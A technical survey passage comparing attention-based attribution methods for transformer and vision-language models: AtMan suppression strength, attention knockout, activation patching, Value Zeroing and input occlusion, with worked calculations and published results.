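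It is therefore surprising that multiplication gave better results than addition when AtMan suppressed similar tokens together. Deiseroth and colleagues explain that addition skews the factors for the similar tokens. A short calculation shows how this could happen. With f = 0.9, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.7 gets a factor of 0.37. Multiplying by this factor lowers the neighbour's score by 63%, which is 0.7 times the chosen token's 90% fall. Adding the logarithm of the factor lowers the neighbour's score by 0.99 and the chosen token's by 2.30, a ratio of only 0.43. Adding the similarity times log(1 − f) instead would bring the ratio back to 0.7. The sweep was also for the multiplicative version, so its settings may not have been the best ones for addition.

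Recent work on steering models through attention mostly uses addition. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, describe a method that keeps language models from giving in to users who insist on a wrong answer. It weakens attention to the user's claim by adding a negative constant to its scores, and strengthens attention to evidence in the prompt. They give a formula for the result. If a token has a share s of a query's attention, adding log(1 − f) changes the share to

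new share = (1 − f)s / (1 − fs)

A fixed f reduces small shares of attention by a greater proportion than large ones. With f = 0.9, a share of 0.01 falls to 0.001 and a share of 0.5 falls to 0.09, but a share of 0.99 falls only to 0.91. He and colleagues avoid this problem when strengthening attention by choosing the share they want and calculating the constant that produces it. The same calculation would work for suppression. Cutting a share of 0.99 to a tenth of its size requires subtracting 6.8 from the score, instead of the 2.3 subtracted when f = 0.9.

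### Very weak suppression gives a gradient

As f approaches 0, AtMan's attributions become something that a single backward pass can compute. Let h_qi be the attention score between query q and token *i* in one head of one layer. Suppression changes it to (1 − f)h_qi, so the score changes by −h_qi per unit of f. For very small changes, the effect on the loss is the change in each score times the slope of the loss with respect to that score, added up over all layers, heads and queries:

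(change in loss) / f → −Σ h_qi × ∂L/∂h_qi

Changing a score in an early layer also changes scores in later layers, but the slope already accounts for this through the chain rule. In this limit AtMan is equivalent to a gradient-based method, so running it as a perturbation method would waste time.

Adding log(1 − f) leads to a simpler limit, −Σ ∂L/∂h_qi, because log(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. The slope itself has an informative form:

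∂L/∂h_qi = a_qi × g_q · (v_i − o_q)

Here a_qi is the attention weight, v_i is the token's value vector, o_q is the head's output for the query, and g_q is the slope of the loss with respect to that output. A token matters more when its weight is large and its value vector differs from the head's current output in a direction that affects the answer. Attention weights give only the first factor.

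The slopes for one query also sum to zero, because raising all its scores equally leaves its attention weights unchanged. With weak additive suppression, the attributions of all positions therefore sum to zero. Attention that one token loses goes to the others, so the method measures each token relative to the tokens that receive its attention. A slightly negative attribution may only mean that a token is less useful than the average of the rest.

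A very small f has two further drawbacks. First, this limit averages to zero for every token over many answers sampled from the unmodified model, because no altered model can predict those answers better on average than the model that produced them. Weak suppression is therefore informative only about a specific target. Second, suppressing similar tokens together adds no information in this limit, because the result for a group is the sum of the single-token attributions, weighted by similarity, so one can calculate it without running the model again.

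### What stronger suppression adds

When the model has more evidence than it needs, stronger suppression can reveal evidence that the gradient misses. The earlier loss, L = log(1 + e^(−10s)), illustrates this if *s* is now the attention weight of the first token in the three-token example. The next table compares the actual increase in loss under additive suppression with the increase the gradient predicts.

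| f | First token's weight | Actual increase in loss | Gradient's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.00035 | 0.00029 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0055 | 0.0014 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.0029 |

The prediction is roughly right at f = 0.1, but at f = 0.9 the actual increase is 67 times the prediction. This is because suppression has removed the surplus, and the answer starts to depend on what remains.

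A gradient also misses interactions between tokens. It treats the effect of a group as the sum of its members' effects, so it can't detect redundancy like that of the ten tokens in the earlier example. AtMan's grouping of similar tokens is therefore only worthwhile if f is large enough that the loss changes nonlinearly.

He and colleagues give a bound that shows what one loses in exchange. For a single query in a single head, suppressing a set of tokens with a combined share s shifts the output by

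Δo = fs(o − v̄) / (1 − fs)

where v̄ is the average value vector of the suppressed tokens, weighted by attention. The gradient predicts the effect of this shift on an answer's score with an error of at most (K/2)|Δo|², where K is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Doubling the shift doubles the predicted effect but quadruples the possible error. With a small shift, the gradient reliably tells us whether the suppressed tokens were helping the answer. With a large one, curvature can outweigh the gradient and even reverse the sign. The bound covers only one output of one head, so it can't say where in a full model this begins.

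Rounding is another reason to avoid a tiny f. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so an effect on the output much smaller than that may disappear.

At the other extreme, strengthening the perturbation eventually stops increasing its effect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a different intervention, adding a vector to the model's internal activations. It reports that effects grow with the square of the strength only near zero, and that the cross-entropy levels off at high strength because the output no longer depends on the prompt. Suppressing attention to one token also has a limit, because the token's attention weight can't fall below zero, but at that limit the output still depends on the rest of the prompt.

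### Problems with removing attention completely

When a token's weight falls to zero, the softmax divides its share s among the other tokens, and each of their weights grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). This factor is 1.05 for a share of 5% and 10 for a share of 90%. The change in loss then reflects both the missing token and the larger weights on the others.

Attention sinks make this a serious problem. A sink is a token that gets a lot of attention but contributes very little, such as the first token of the prompt or the background patches that Kang and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5. Suppose a sink has 90% of a head's attention and a value vector close to zero. The head's output is small, because only the remaining 10% of the attention carries content. Masking the sink makes this output about ten times as large, and additive suppression with f = 0.9 makes it about five times as large. The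 loss may therefore rise sharply even though the sink carried no information about the answer.

Kang and colleagues found that masking the image sinks hardly affected performance, whereas masking the same number of random image tokens reduced it considerably. This seems to contradict the previous point, but a prompt usually contains several sinks. If attention moves from one sink to another, as in the earlier VisiPruner example, the heads can work much as before.

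The outcome is very different if the attention goes to tokens with content. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on all sinks to other image tokens. Doing this only in heads that focus on the image raised accuracy on POPE, a test for hallucinated objects, from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did it in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers, and its scores on all three benchmarks fell to 0.

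Experiments with robots suggest that tokens without content can matter. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) blocked attention in π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Blocking attention from the actions to all text reduced the success rate by nearly 14 percentage points on average over four sets of tasks, but blocking attention to the instruction alone reduced it by only 1.3 points. The rest of the text was a start marker and a line break, so blocking those seems to have caused most of the drop. Readers of attributions should probably look at such structural tokens separately.

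Masking the first token also leaves the softmax undefined for that token's query, because under a causal mask the first token can attend only to itself. The formula from He and colleagues therefore requires some attention outside the masked tokens. With any f below 1, the first token keeps a weight of 1 at its own position.

A more general objection is that full masking puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. The causal mask hides later tokens, but an ordinary text generator with full attention is never trained to predict text when a passage in the middle is hidden from all later positions. The evidence on how much this matters is fairly reassuring. He et al. compared masking a user's claim with deleting it from the prompt. On 55 short questions where the claim was correct, Qwen3.5-9B gave exactly the same reply both ways in 52 cases, and the probability of the correct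 answer was on average only 0.011 lower with masking than with deletion.

Their larger test is less clear-cut. It included only questions that the model had answered correctly without any claim, so deleting a correct claim should give an accuracy of about 100%, but masking it gave 92.9%. Many of these questions involved several hundred tokens of reasoning, over which small differences can accumulate, and the automatic selection of the claim's tokens may have been imperfect. Masking a single word may disturb the model more than these figures suggest, because deleting "burgers" from the middle of a sentence doesn't leave a normal prompt, as deleting a whole sentence does.

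Vision-language models also tolerate a lot of masking. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) stopped text tokens in LLaVA-1.5 from attending to selected image tokens. Masking the 90% of image tokens that received the least attention hardly affected performance, but masking the 10% that received the most cut it by more than half on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. If masking itself broke the model, masking 90% of the tokens should have done more damage than masking 10%.

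Masking sometimes even improved the answers. The model answered a question about an image containing text with "Burry", but when some image tokens were masked, its attention gathered around the relevant region and it correctly answered "Metrolink". A token with a negative attribution may therefore have been evidence for a different answer, or it may only have taken attention from better evidence. The same team also counted a question as correct if at least one of several masks led to the right answer, which raised accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 55.6% to 61.6%. This scoring exaggerates the benefit because it uses the correct answer to choose the best mask.

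Full masking also has an advantage over deletion because it keeps every other token in its original position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) therefore uses it to test attributions, including AtMan's, by hiding up to 20% of the context. Full masking measures the model's behaviour without a token, which differs slightly from what AtMan measures at f = 0.9.

### Strength in recent steering experiments

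Steering experiments provide the most direct measurements of how strength affects a model. He and colleagues varied the suppression of a user's claim in Qwen3.5-9B while keeping everything else fixed. Their settings correspond to additive suppression with the following values of f:

| f | Followed a wrong claim | Accuracy when the claim was correct |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.5% | 97.3% |
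| 0.5 | 14.6% | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 6.0% | 97.8% |
| 0.8 | 4.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 92.9% |

The claim's influence falls steadily as f increases, with most of the drop before f = 0.7. It changes little between 0.9 and 1, so AtMan's default strength had nearly the same effect as full masking in this test. He and colleagues chose values equivalent to f between 0.6 and 0.9 across five models, and for Qwen2.5-14B they chose 0.9 for single questions but 0.7 for dialogues. They wanted to balance resisting wrong claims with answering well, and the best strength for attribution may be different. Still, the variation makes it unlikely that one value is best for every model.

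Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, measured the effect of perturbation strength in a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed it six-panel comic strips and tried to make it describe a particular panel. In 100 of the model's 1,152 heads, they added a constant δ to the scores of that panel's tokens and subtracted δ from those of the other panels. The model described the chosen panel in 33% of cases with δ = 1, compared with 17% for random guessing. This rose to 80% with δ = 10 and stayed between 77% and 83% up to δ = 10,000.

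The softmax explains this plateau. The intervention multiplies the chosen panel's weight relative to the others by e^(2δ), about 7 for δ = 1 and nearly 500 million for δ = 10. At δ = 10, there is practically no attention left to take from the other panels. Additive suppression with f = 0.9 changes relative weights by a factor of 10, equivalent to δ = 1.15. So a strength that comes close to full masking for a sentence in one model may be weak for part of an image in another, at least when applied to only some of the heads.

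A strong change in attention can also have a small effect. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a driving model paid more attention to other road users. The planned path moved further as the added constant increased, but a constant of 4, which multiplies relative weights by 55, moved it by only about 17 cm on average. In three cases with repeated runs, the random variation between paths was 30 times as large as the effect of steering. The researchers could measure the effect only by using the same random seed with and without the intervention. AtMan doesn't have this problem, because it calculates the loss of a fixed target without sampling.

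Stronger steering can also damage a model's answers in general. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports steering Llama-3.1-8B by changing its queries, which shifts all of their attention scores. The intended effect grew with strength, but the answers became almost useless on two of the four tasks. The proposed explanation is that attention moved away from tokens with critical information. In attribution, such damage would raise the loss for reasons that have little to do with the suppressed token. A simple check is to compare the token rankings at two or three strengths. If a token ranks first only near f = 1, redistributed attention may be responsible, although a token with a lot of surplus evidence would show the same pattern.

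### How many layers to perturb

Perturbing more layers also makes the intervention stronger. Deiseroth and colleagues tested each layer separately on a subset of OpenImages, and no single layer matched the precision of 66 and recall of 24 that they got by perturbing all of them.

The gradient limit helps make precise Deiseroth and colleagues' idea that skip connections make a "critical mass" of layers necessary. For very small f, the effect of suppressing a token in all layers is exactly the sum of the effects in the separate layers, so a critical mass can exist only at larger f, when layers can substitute for one another. If ten layers each deliver a tenth of the evidence, the arithmetic is the same as for ten redundant image tokens, and blocking any one of them has almost no effect. One could test the hypothesis by comparing the increase in loss from suppressing the token in all layers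 together with the sum of the increases from suppressing it in each layer alone. One can't test it with precision and recall, which Deiseroth and colleagues measured.

To a first approximation, using the same f in every layer weakens each route from token *i* to the answer only once, so the suppression doesn't multiply across layers. A route can leave position *i* in any layer, but it leaves only once, and after that it depends on attention to other positions, which AtMan doesn't change.

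Perturbing a few neighbouring layers is a compromise that can show where information moves. Shi and colleagues blocked windows of three, five or seven layers to keep information from bypassing a single blocked layer. If blocking all layers is destructive but blocking any one window has only a mild effect, the information probably travels through many layers. There is a bottleneck if blocking one narrow window is enough to cause the damage, which Shi and colleagues found for images in π0.5.

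Changing every head in every layer can be too much when the intervention is strong. In Gandikota and Bau's experiment, redirecting 100 heads worked in 83% of cases, redirecting 200 worked in 73%, and redirecting all 1,152 worked in only 0.9%, because the model stopped producing sensible text. That intervention is much more drastic than AtMan's, since it forces the heads towards a single panel, whereas AtMan takes attention away from one token or group. Still, the result suggests that a large f is riskier with a low κ, which makes the groups bigger. Restricting AtMan to selected heads would reduce the risk, but it would require finding the right heads first and might miss other routes.

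In some newer models, changing the attention scores in every layer that has them isn't enough to suppress a token. Of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-9B, 8 use softmax attention and 24 use linear attention, which has no score for each pair of tokens and instead writes every token into a running summary of the text. He et al. found that masking a claim in the softmax layers alone did not reproduce the effect of deleting it, because the claim still entered the summary. They also had to reduce how strongly the linear layers write the claim's tokens. AtMan would need a similar extension to cover all the routes by which a token can affect the output of such a model.

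## What is learned by cutting attention links or erasing value vectors?

AtMan measures how much an input token influences an output, but not the path that influence takes. In a vision-language model, information from the image can reach the position that predicts the answer directly or through the question tokens. Attention knockout tests whether the model depends on a particular path by blocking attention between chosen tokens. Activation patching replaces the activations at certain positions with those from another input and tests whether the answer changes accordingly. Value Zeroing measures how much one token's vector changes within a single layer when another token's value vector is set to zero.

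### How attention knockout works

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in 2023 to study how language models recall facts. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted it to models that take images. One chooses a set of sources and a set of receivers, and adds a second mask to the causal mask so that the receivers can't attend to the sources:

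M[p, q] = −∞ if p is a receiver and q is a source, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the row of the query and q is the column of the key.

Suppose positions 1 and 2 hold image tokens, positions 3 and 4 hold the question, and the model predicts its answer at position 5. Cutting the links from image to question changes four entries of the mask: (3,1), (3,2), (4,1) and (4,2). Cutting the links from image to answer changes only (5,1) and (5,2), so image information can still reach position 5 through the question. AtMan weakens attention to token 1 from every position, which changes the whole column from (1,1) to (5,1). This affects both the direct route to the answer and the route through the question, so AtMan doesn't separate their effects.

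Which layers are blocked depends on the purpose of the experiment. Zhang and colleagues block nine neighbouring layers at a time and slide this window through the network to find out where information moves. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) uses the same width because information can bypass narrower windows. Other experiments block every layer to test the route as a whole.

Both teams report the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

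change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁ × 100%

where p₁ is the probability before the knockout and p₂ the probability after it. For a single answer this is equivalent to AtMan's change in loss, which is −log(p₂/p₁), but the two behave differently in averages because a relative change can't go below −100%. If the probability falls from 90% to 0.9%, the change is −99%. If it falls to 0.009%, the change is −99.99%, which looks almost the same, although the loss has risen by 9.2 instead of 4.6.

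### Cutting the routes from image to answer

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on six kinds of questions about photographs, with about 920 questions of each kind, nearly all of which the model answered correctly. Blocking the last position from attending to the image had little effect for most kinds of questions. Blocking it from attending to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% in the middle layers for questions such as whether a door is made of wood or metal. Blocking the question from attending to the image lowered the probability the most, by about 60% on average in the lowest layers and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six kinds of questions.

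Zhang and colleagues then separated the image patches that showed objects mentioned in the question from all other patches. Cutting off the other patches caused most of the damage in the lowest layers, while cutting off the mentioned objects caused most of the damage around layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens receive general information about the picture early on and the relevant details somewhat later.

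Their inference that the last position contains nothing crucial of its own is weaker. They base it on the finding that blocking this position from attending to itself made almost no difference, but the knockout couldn't have removed the information in the position's own vector, because skip connections carry it to later layers.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied longer outputs. They had InternVL2-76B describe 80 photographs with and without a knockout, and used a language model to compare the objects mentioned in the two descriptions. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of objects in the knockout description that were also in the original with the share of the original objects that the knockout description still mentions. For a photograph of a cat in a bathroom sink, one knockout description mentioned the cat and the sink but left out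 five other objects, which gives an F1 of 0.44.

When Kaduri and colleagues cut only the generated tokens off from the image, in all layers, the average F1 was 0.4. The model still described the main objects but left out details such as a smartphone and a tube of toothpaste. The prompt tokens must therefore have passed on a good deal of visual information, even though the prompt was just "describe the image". When they cut only the prompt off from the image, the F1 was 0.

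That zero should be interpreted with care, because in the published examples the model apologised that it couldn't describe images, rather than describing them badly, even though the generated tokens could still attend to the whole image. The prompt tokens may normally carry a summary of the picture that the description depends on, as Kaduri and colleagues believe. But the model may also use those positions to register that there is an image to describe, and the refusals are consistent with either explanation.

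Restoring the links in layers 20 to 40 alone brought the F1 back to between 0.75 and 0.81, even though the prompt and the generated tokens were both cut off from the image in every other layer. Ambiguity in identifying objects limits the score to roughly 0.8, so about a quarter of the layers were enough for nearly all of the transfer.

It is also useful to keep a few links and cut the rest. Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2 process an image with the prompt "describe the image", then asked it yes-or-no questions while giving it access only to the stored prompt tokens and the 5% of image tokens with the most attention. Accuracy averaged 81.5%, compared with 84.8% when the model processed the full image for each question. With the prompt tokens alone it was 61.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The prompt tokens therefore hold a rough summary of the image that can't replace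 it for questions about details.

Kim and colleagues ran similar tests on video. They trained an image model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, to answer questions about videos, each given as eight frames of 144 tokens. Blocking attention between frames in the first half of the layers reduced accuracy by 18% to 61% on questions from five tasks that the model had previously answered correctly. For example, the model then answered that a sphere moving right was moving left. Blocking the same links barely affected the original image model on most tasks, so the dependence on links between frames came from the video training.

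Kim and colleagues then kept only the routes that had seemed important and blocked everything else, including all direct links from the video to the last position. This left 42% of the attention links:

| Links kept | TVBench accuracy | TOMATO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.5 | 30.2 |
| 42%, chosen from the knockout results | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| 42%, chosen at random | 40.1 | 23.1 |

Kim and colleagues used tasks from TVBench to choose the routes, so TOMATO is the fairer test. The selected links preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy on TOMATO too.

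Knockout can also change an answer's probability without showing that evidence flowed through the blocked link. Blocking the last position from attending to a wrong answer option made the correct option more likely. Kim and colleagues think this is because the task becomes easier with one fewer option.

### A route the model can do without may still be in use

If a knockout has little effect, either the model doesn't use that route or it relies on another when that route is cut. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, raise this objection to earlier work and use activation patching to address it.

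Patching needs two images that have different answers to the same question, such as a photograph and its mirror image for a question about left and right. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the mirror image and save the vectors at certain positions, such as those of the question tokens.
2. Run the model on the original photograph, but overwrite the vectors at those positions with the saved ones.
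3. Check how far the answer has moved towards the one for the mirror image.

All the attention links stay open, so the model has no reason to switch routes. Salazar and colleagues measure the shift with a restoration score:

restoration = [P(new answer, patched) − P(new answer, original)] / [P(new answer, mirror image) − P(new answer, original)]

If "right" has a probability of 0.02 for the original photograph, 0.92 for the mirror image and 0.47 after patching, the score is (0.47 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.5.

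The table compares knockouts and patching for Qwen3-VL-4B on natural photographs. The knockouts cover all layers, and their results are changes in accuracy in percentage points. For patching, Salazar and colleagues replaced the vectors of all question tokens in all layers.

| Task | Image to last position cut | Image to question cut | Question to last position cut | Answers that followed the patched question tokens |
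|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 3.3% |
| Relate two objects | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | 91.4% |
| Locate an object in the picture | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | 89.9% |

Object naming shows why the objection matters. The patched question tokens changed the answer in only 3.3% of cases, so the model was evidently reading the object's identity directly from the image tokens. Yet cutting that direct link didn't hurt performance. Salazar and colleagues confirmed that the model had a fallback. When they replaced the image with noise and inserted question-token vectors from a run with the real image, the model still named the object correctly in 81.9% of cases. The question tokens therefore also contained the answer, but the model didn't rely on them while the image was available.

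Their main findings also held for InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5. But the route depends on the details of the task. With simple coloured shapes instead of photographs, Qwen3-VL located objects by reading the image tokens directly. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the question tokens to name an object. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions contained the answer options, which may partly explain why they found so little direct flow from the image.

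Patching isn't conclusive either. It makes the question tokens conflict with the image tokens, which doesn't happen in an ordinary run, and tests which of them determines the answer. The 3.3% for object naming therefore can't rule out that question tokens add some support when the two agree. In the second row of the table, the answers clearly depended on the question tokens, yet cutting the question off from the last position lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the information passed through special tokens they hadn't blocked, or that the model switched to the direct route.

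AtMan is less exposed to this kind of switching, because it weakens the direct and indirect routes out of an image token together.

### Cutting off the image partway through an answer

How much a model needs an attention link can also change as it writes. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked attention to the image from a chosen point in the answer onwards. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave only a final answer, blocking the answer's attention to the image did not reduce accuracy, as long as the question tokens could attend to it. When the model reasoned step by step, accuracy fell. On a task that involved counting coloured shapes, the loss was largest when the block began at the first answer token, about two thirds as large when it began after 32 tokens, and small when it began after 64.

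The loss depended on whether the text already contained the necessary facts. It disappeared when the text listed the objects with their colours, but not when the list left the colours out. Osaka and colleagues also used a form of patching, replacing the stored keys and values of the image tokens with those from a picture with a different number of objects in the relevant colour. The model's answers shifted towards the count in the other picture when the replacement came before the model had written down the colours, but they found no such shift when it came afterwards. They showed this only for one model and for synthetic images.

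The vectors at the text positions evidently contain visual information that the words themselves don't express. Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer twice, once after letting the question tokens attend to the image and once after blocking them from doing so. Cutting off the image from then on lowered accuracy by 6 points when the question tokens had attended to it and by 14 points when they hadn't.

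These results suggest that AtMan may give an image a low attribution for an answer that ultimately came from it. Suppose a model writes out the colours of several objects and then answers "three". When AtMan explains "three", it suppresses the image tokens but keeps the earlier part of the response fixed, so the colours remain in the text. Computing attributions for the colour words as well should reveal that the answer depends on the image.

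### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing to measure how much token *i* takes from token *j* in one layer. It sets the value vector of token *j* to zero in every head but leaves the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. It then recomputes the layer's output for token *i*, including the skip connections and the feed-forward network, and compares this with the original output:

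Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(xᵢ, xᵢ without *j*)

This is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the vector still points in the same direction. Repeating the calculation for every *j* gives a map of the whole layer. The formula uses no output or target token, so the map shows how the layer mixes information, not what the model uses to produce a particular answer.

Knockout redistributes the blocked attention to other tokens, but Value Zeroing does not. In the earlier example of a sink with 90% of a head's attention, masking the sink made the head's output about ten times as large. Zeroing the sink's value would barely change the output, which seems right for a token that contributes almost nothing.

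However, zero isn't always a neutral replacement. Suppose two tokens each get half of the attention and both have a value of 10, using single numbers in place of vectors. The output is 10. Knocking out one token leaves the output at 10, because the other supplies the same information, but zeroing its value cuts the output to 5. Value Zeroing can therefore rate a token as important even when other tokens could replace its content, while knockout doesn't.

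### The three evaluations from 2023

The original tests used BERT and two similar text encoders, all of which can attend to words on both sides of a gap. The models had to fill in a hidden word whose form depends on another word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" determines that the hidden verb is "do", not "does".

One evaluation measured how much of the total score each method gave to the word that grammatically determines how a gap should be filled. Value Zeroing gave this word a larger share than the other measures of mixing did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. The evaluation assumes that a model relies on this word when it fills the gap correctly.

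Another evaluation used a simple classifier, trained on the vectors from each layer, to measure how well they encoded whether the hidden word was singular or plural. It tested whether this encoding improved in the layers where a method reported more use of the decisive word. The last evaluation replaced each word with a blank and compared the drop in the probability of the correct answer with the word's score, using rollout to combine the scores from all layers. The table gives rank correlations for BERT, with values after additional training on the task in brackets.

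| Measure | Correlation with the classifier, across layers | Correlation with blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.10 (0.08) | −0.10 (−0.07) |
| Attention weight and length of value vector | 0.52 (0.56) | 0.19 (0.14) |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 (0.64) | 0.26 (0.31) |

Value Zeroing did best in both comparisons, but the evidence is modest. BERT has only 12 layers, so the correlation across layers is computed from very few points. Value Zeroing's correlation with blanking out words, a direct test of their effect on the output, is only about 0.3, so the two methods often rank words differently. These tests show that Value Zeroing improved on attention weights in text encoders, but not how it performs in current vision-language models.

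### What later work did with Value Zeroing

*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) applied value zeroing to speech recognition. In French, "livre" and "livres" sound the same, so a model has to choose the spelling from a neighbouring word such as "le" or "les". A spoken word covers 19 audio tokens on average, and the values of all these tokens were zeroed together. In encoder-only models, the audio of the neighbouring word contributed clearly to the vectors of the ambiguous one. In Whisper, which has a separate decoder that writes the text, that audio contributed little, and the decoder relied mostly on the neighbouring word it had already written.

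More recent research on mixing within layers covers larger text generators. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compares four measures in models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each using more information about the value vectors than the one before. It also warns that deleting tokens without meaning can distort such comparisons, which is the same problem seen with attention sinks.

In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) gave BERT and GPT-2 short biographies containing two to six words that revealed a person's gender, and had the models predict a later pronoun. According to Value Zeroing, BERT's vector for the pronoun drew mainly on the earliest of these words, and GPT-2's on the latest. Because this doesn't show that the models used the information in their predictions, the researchers also patched value vectors, replacing one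 word's vector with the vector from a version of the text about someone of the opposite gender and measuring how much less likely the correct pronoun became.

The two methods mostly agreed, except for GPT-2 with only two clues, usually a first name and a surname. Patching the first name affected the prediction more, which makes sense because a surname rarely reveals a person's gender.

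## How can importance be estimated by changing only the input?

AtMan, attention knockout and Value Zeroing all change the model's internal computation. A simpler approach changes the text or the picture and leaves the model alone. Leave-one-out removes one token, keeps the rest and runs the model again:

importance of token *i* = L(target | input without *i*) − L(target | input)

Occlusion applies the same idea to images by covering one region at a time and recording how much less likely the answer becomes. The results of both methods depend on what replaces the missing part, and both can miss evidence that appears more than once.

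### What takes the place of a missing token

Deleting a word from a prompt can change its grammar as well as its meaning. Without "burgers", the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" becomes "Ben likes to eat and", where the next word should be a verb such as "drink", so "fries" would become less likely for grammatical reasons alone. Replacing the word with a padding token avoids this and keeps the later tokens in their positions, but a model may never have learned to process a padding token in the middle of a sentence.

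When part of an image is removed, something has to fill the gap, usually black, an average colour, noise or a blurred copy of the region. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) examines the effect of blacking out 16×16-pixel patches on ResNet-50, an image classifier that slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels. As more patches were covered, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image covered, the predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Even covering unimportant patches quickly changed the prediction, so an occlusion score for this model partly measures how much the black patches themselves shift predictions towards those unrelated classes.

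A vision transformer needs no filler, because attention works on any number of tokens. The tokens for the hidden region can be dropped after the position information is added to the patch embeddings. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, it mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" depending on which patches were covered, while the transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". Training ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches missing also reduced the problem, but this requires a new model.

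Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, built an attribution method on dropping tokens. It clusters the model's internal activations into 1,024 patterns, and for each pattern it keeps the 98 of 196 image tokens with the highest values. It then runs the model on each of these subsets. If M_ij is 1 when subset *j* contains token *i* and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the probability of the target class for that subset, then

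score of token *i* = Σⱼ w_j M_ij / Σⱼ M_ij

This is the average probability over the runs that included the token.

One of their examples shows a problem with using probabilities to measure importance. The model was 99.8% confident that a bird labelled "kite" was a bald eagle, and gave "kite" a probability of 0.04%. The map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, but the map for "kite" highlighted the background. The softmax probably explains this, since hiding the bird takes probability away from "bald eagle" and leaves more for every other class, including "kite".

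Englebert and colleagues tested only image classifiers. In a vision-language model with an image encoder, one would have to drop the tokens before the encoder, because the encoder spreads some of each token's information to its neighbours. If the model merges 2×2 blocks of vectors, as ZAYA1-VL-8B does, one would also have to drop whole blocks together.

The choice of filler also affects tests of attributions. The insertion test starts with a hidden image, reveals the pixels in order of attribution and averages the class probability along the way. Englebert and colleagues applied it to 11 methods on a standard vision transformer. Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, came first when the pixels were hidden with blur (0.69) and last when they were hidden with black (0.16), although its attributions were the same both times.

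### Plausible words as replacements

For text, a more natural filler is another word that fits. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, take replacements from RoBERTa, a language model that fills gaps using the words on both sides. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Pick 30% of the input tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's suggestions.
2. Measure the fall in the target's probability, Δp.
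3. Add log((1 + Δp)/(1 − Δp)) to the score of every replaced token, and subtract the same amount from the score of every other token.
4. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores, and stop if the target is still among the model's three likeliest next tokens.

If the probability falls by 0.6, for example, each replaced token gains 1.39 and every other token loses 1.39. A single round can't separate the important word from the words replaced with it, but over many random rounds only the important word keeps gaining. At the end, a softmax makes all the scores positive, so they don't show which words made the target less likely. In a prompt about a hotel stay in Tennessee that GPT-2 completed with "Nashville", the method gave high scores to "Tennessee" and "city" and mostly low scores to an irrelevant sentence about a phone call.

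Zhao and Shan also tried replacing tokens with random words and with random words of the same part of speech. The table averages their results over six text generators with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when mainly the high-scoring tokens are erased, and sufficiency measures how little it changes when mainly those tokens are kept. Higher is better for both, and random attributions would score zero.

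| Replacement | Rounds needed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's suggestion | 247 | 1.39 | 4.23 |
| Random word | 4,082 | 1.30 | 6.92 |
| Random word, same part of speech | 2,283 | 1.32 | 3.07 |

Using plausible words instead of random ones made the method about 17 times faster but didn't clearly improve the attributions. Random words scored higher on comprehensiveness for all six models. The test may partly explain this, because it erases tokens by setting random entries of their vectors to zero, which also produces unnatural input. With RoBERTa's suggestions, the method still beat seven others, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, in 17 of 18 averaged comparisons.

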